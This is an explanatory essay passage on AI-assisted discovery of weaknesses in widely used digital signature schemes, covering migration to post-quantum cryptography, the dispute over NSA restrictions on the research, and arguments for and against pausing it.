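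### A weakness with no vendor and no patch

A software vendor can fix a missing length check by changing a line of code. But if the mathematics behind a digital signature is weak, every program that implements it correctly is weak too. There is then no single vendor to notify, and notifying all of them amounts to telling the public.

Fixing the flaw means replacing the method, and both ends of a connection have to support the new one. Replacements can also be too big for old equipment. A signature under one of NIST's new standards takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. Each Galileo satellite can spare 20 bits per second for authentication, so it would need about 16 minutes to send one. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. If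 the air-surveillance sensor's signing chip can run only the old method, the unit will have to replace the chip or the sensor. Until it does, an adversary who can calculate the private key could sign false images.

Even completely replacing an encryption method can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. Organisations can at least prepare for the next weakness by making encryption methods easy to swap, which Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls the real measure of readiness.

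### Whether to pause the research

Accounts of what NSA wanted from the companies differ. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that NSA had already shut the research down and had proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributes the plan for sweeping restrictions to two people familiar with it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI.

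In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies undertook to:

- move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, critical ones first, instead of several years later;
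- restrict access to the findings and withhold their methods and exact discovery dates;
- strengthen safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

They did not announce a pause or set a date for publishing the details. Ordinary coordinated disclosure sets such a date, and without one NSA could use the weaknesses for as long as others kept using the old methods. Seeing future findings first would add to that advantage. NSA's public warning is evidence that it took defence seriously, but Soghoian thinks the equities process favours secrecy and asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer.

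Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. She won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She accepts that finders may need to withhold details while others assess a discovery and prepare defences. But she argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. In her view, a pause would leave defenders knowing less without stopping adversaries. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry and independent experts have also told officials that controls on this research would harm national security.

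The best reply to her is that an attack might be stolen. If China's researchers are well behind, they might steal a practical attack from an American laboratory before they could build their own. This supports tight security, and perhaps a limit on turning a known weakness into a working attack, since organisations can replace the old method without seeing the attack.

Research into cryptographic weaknesses shouldn't stop entirely, because somebody has to test the replacements for current schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic published the result in July, when no production system was affected. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and anyone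 could check it by running the code. Under a blanket pause, engineers might have built HAWK into sensors and satellites before anyone found the weakness.
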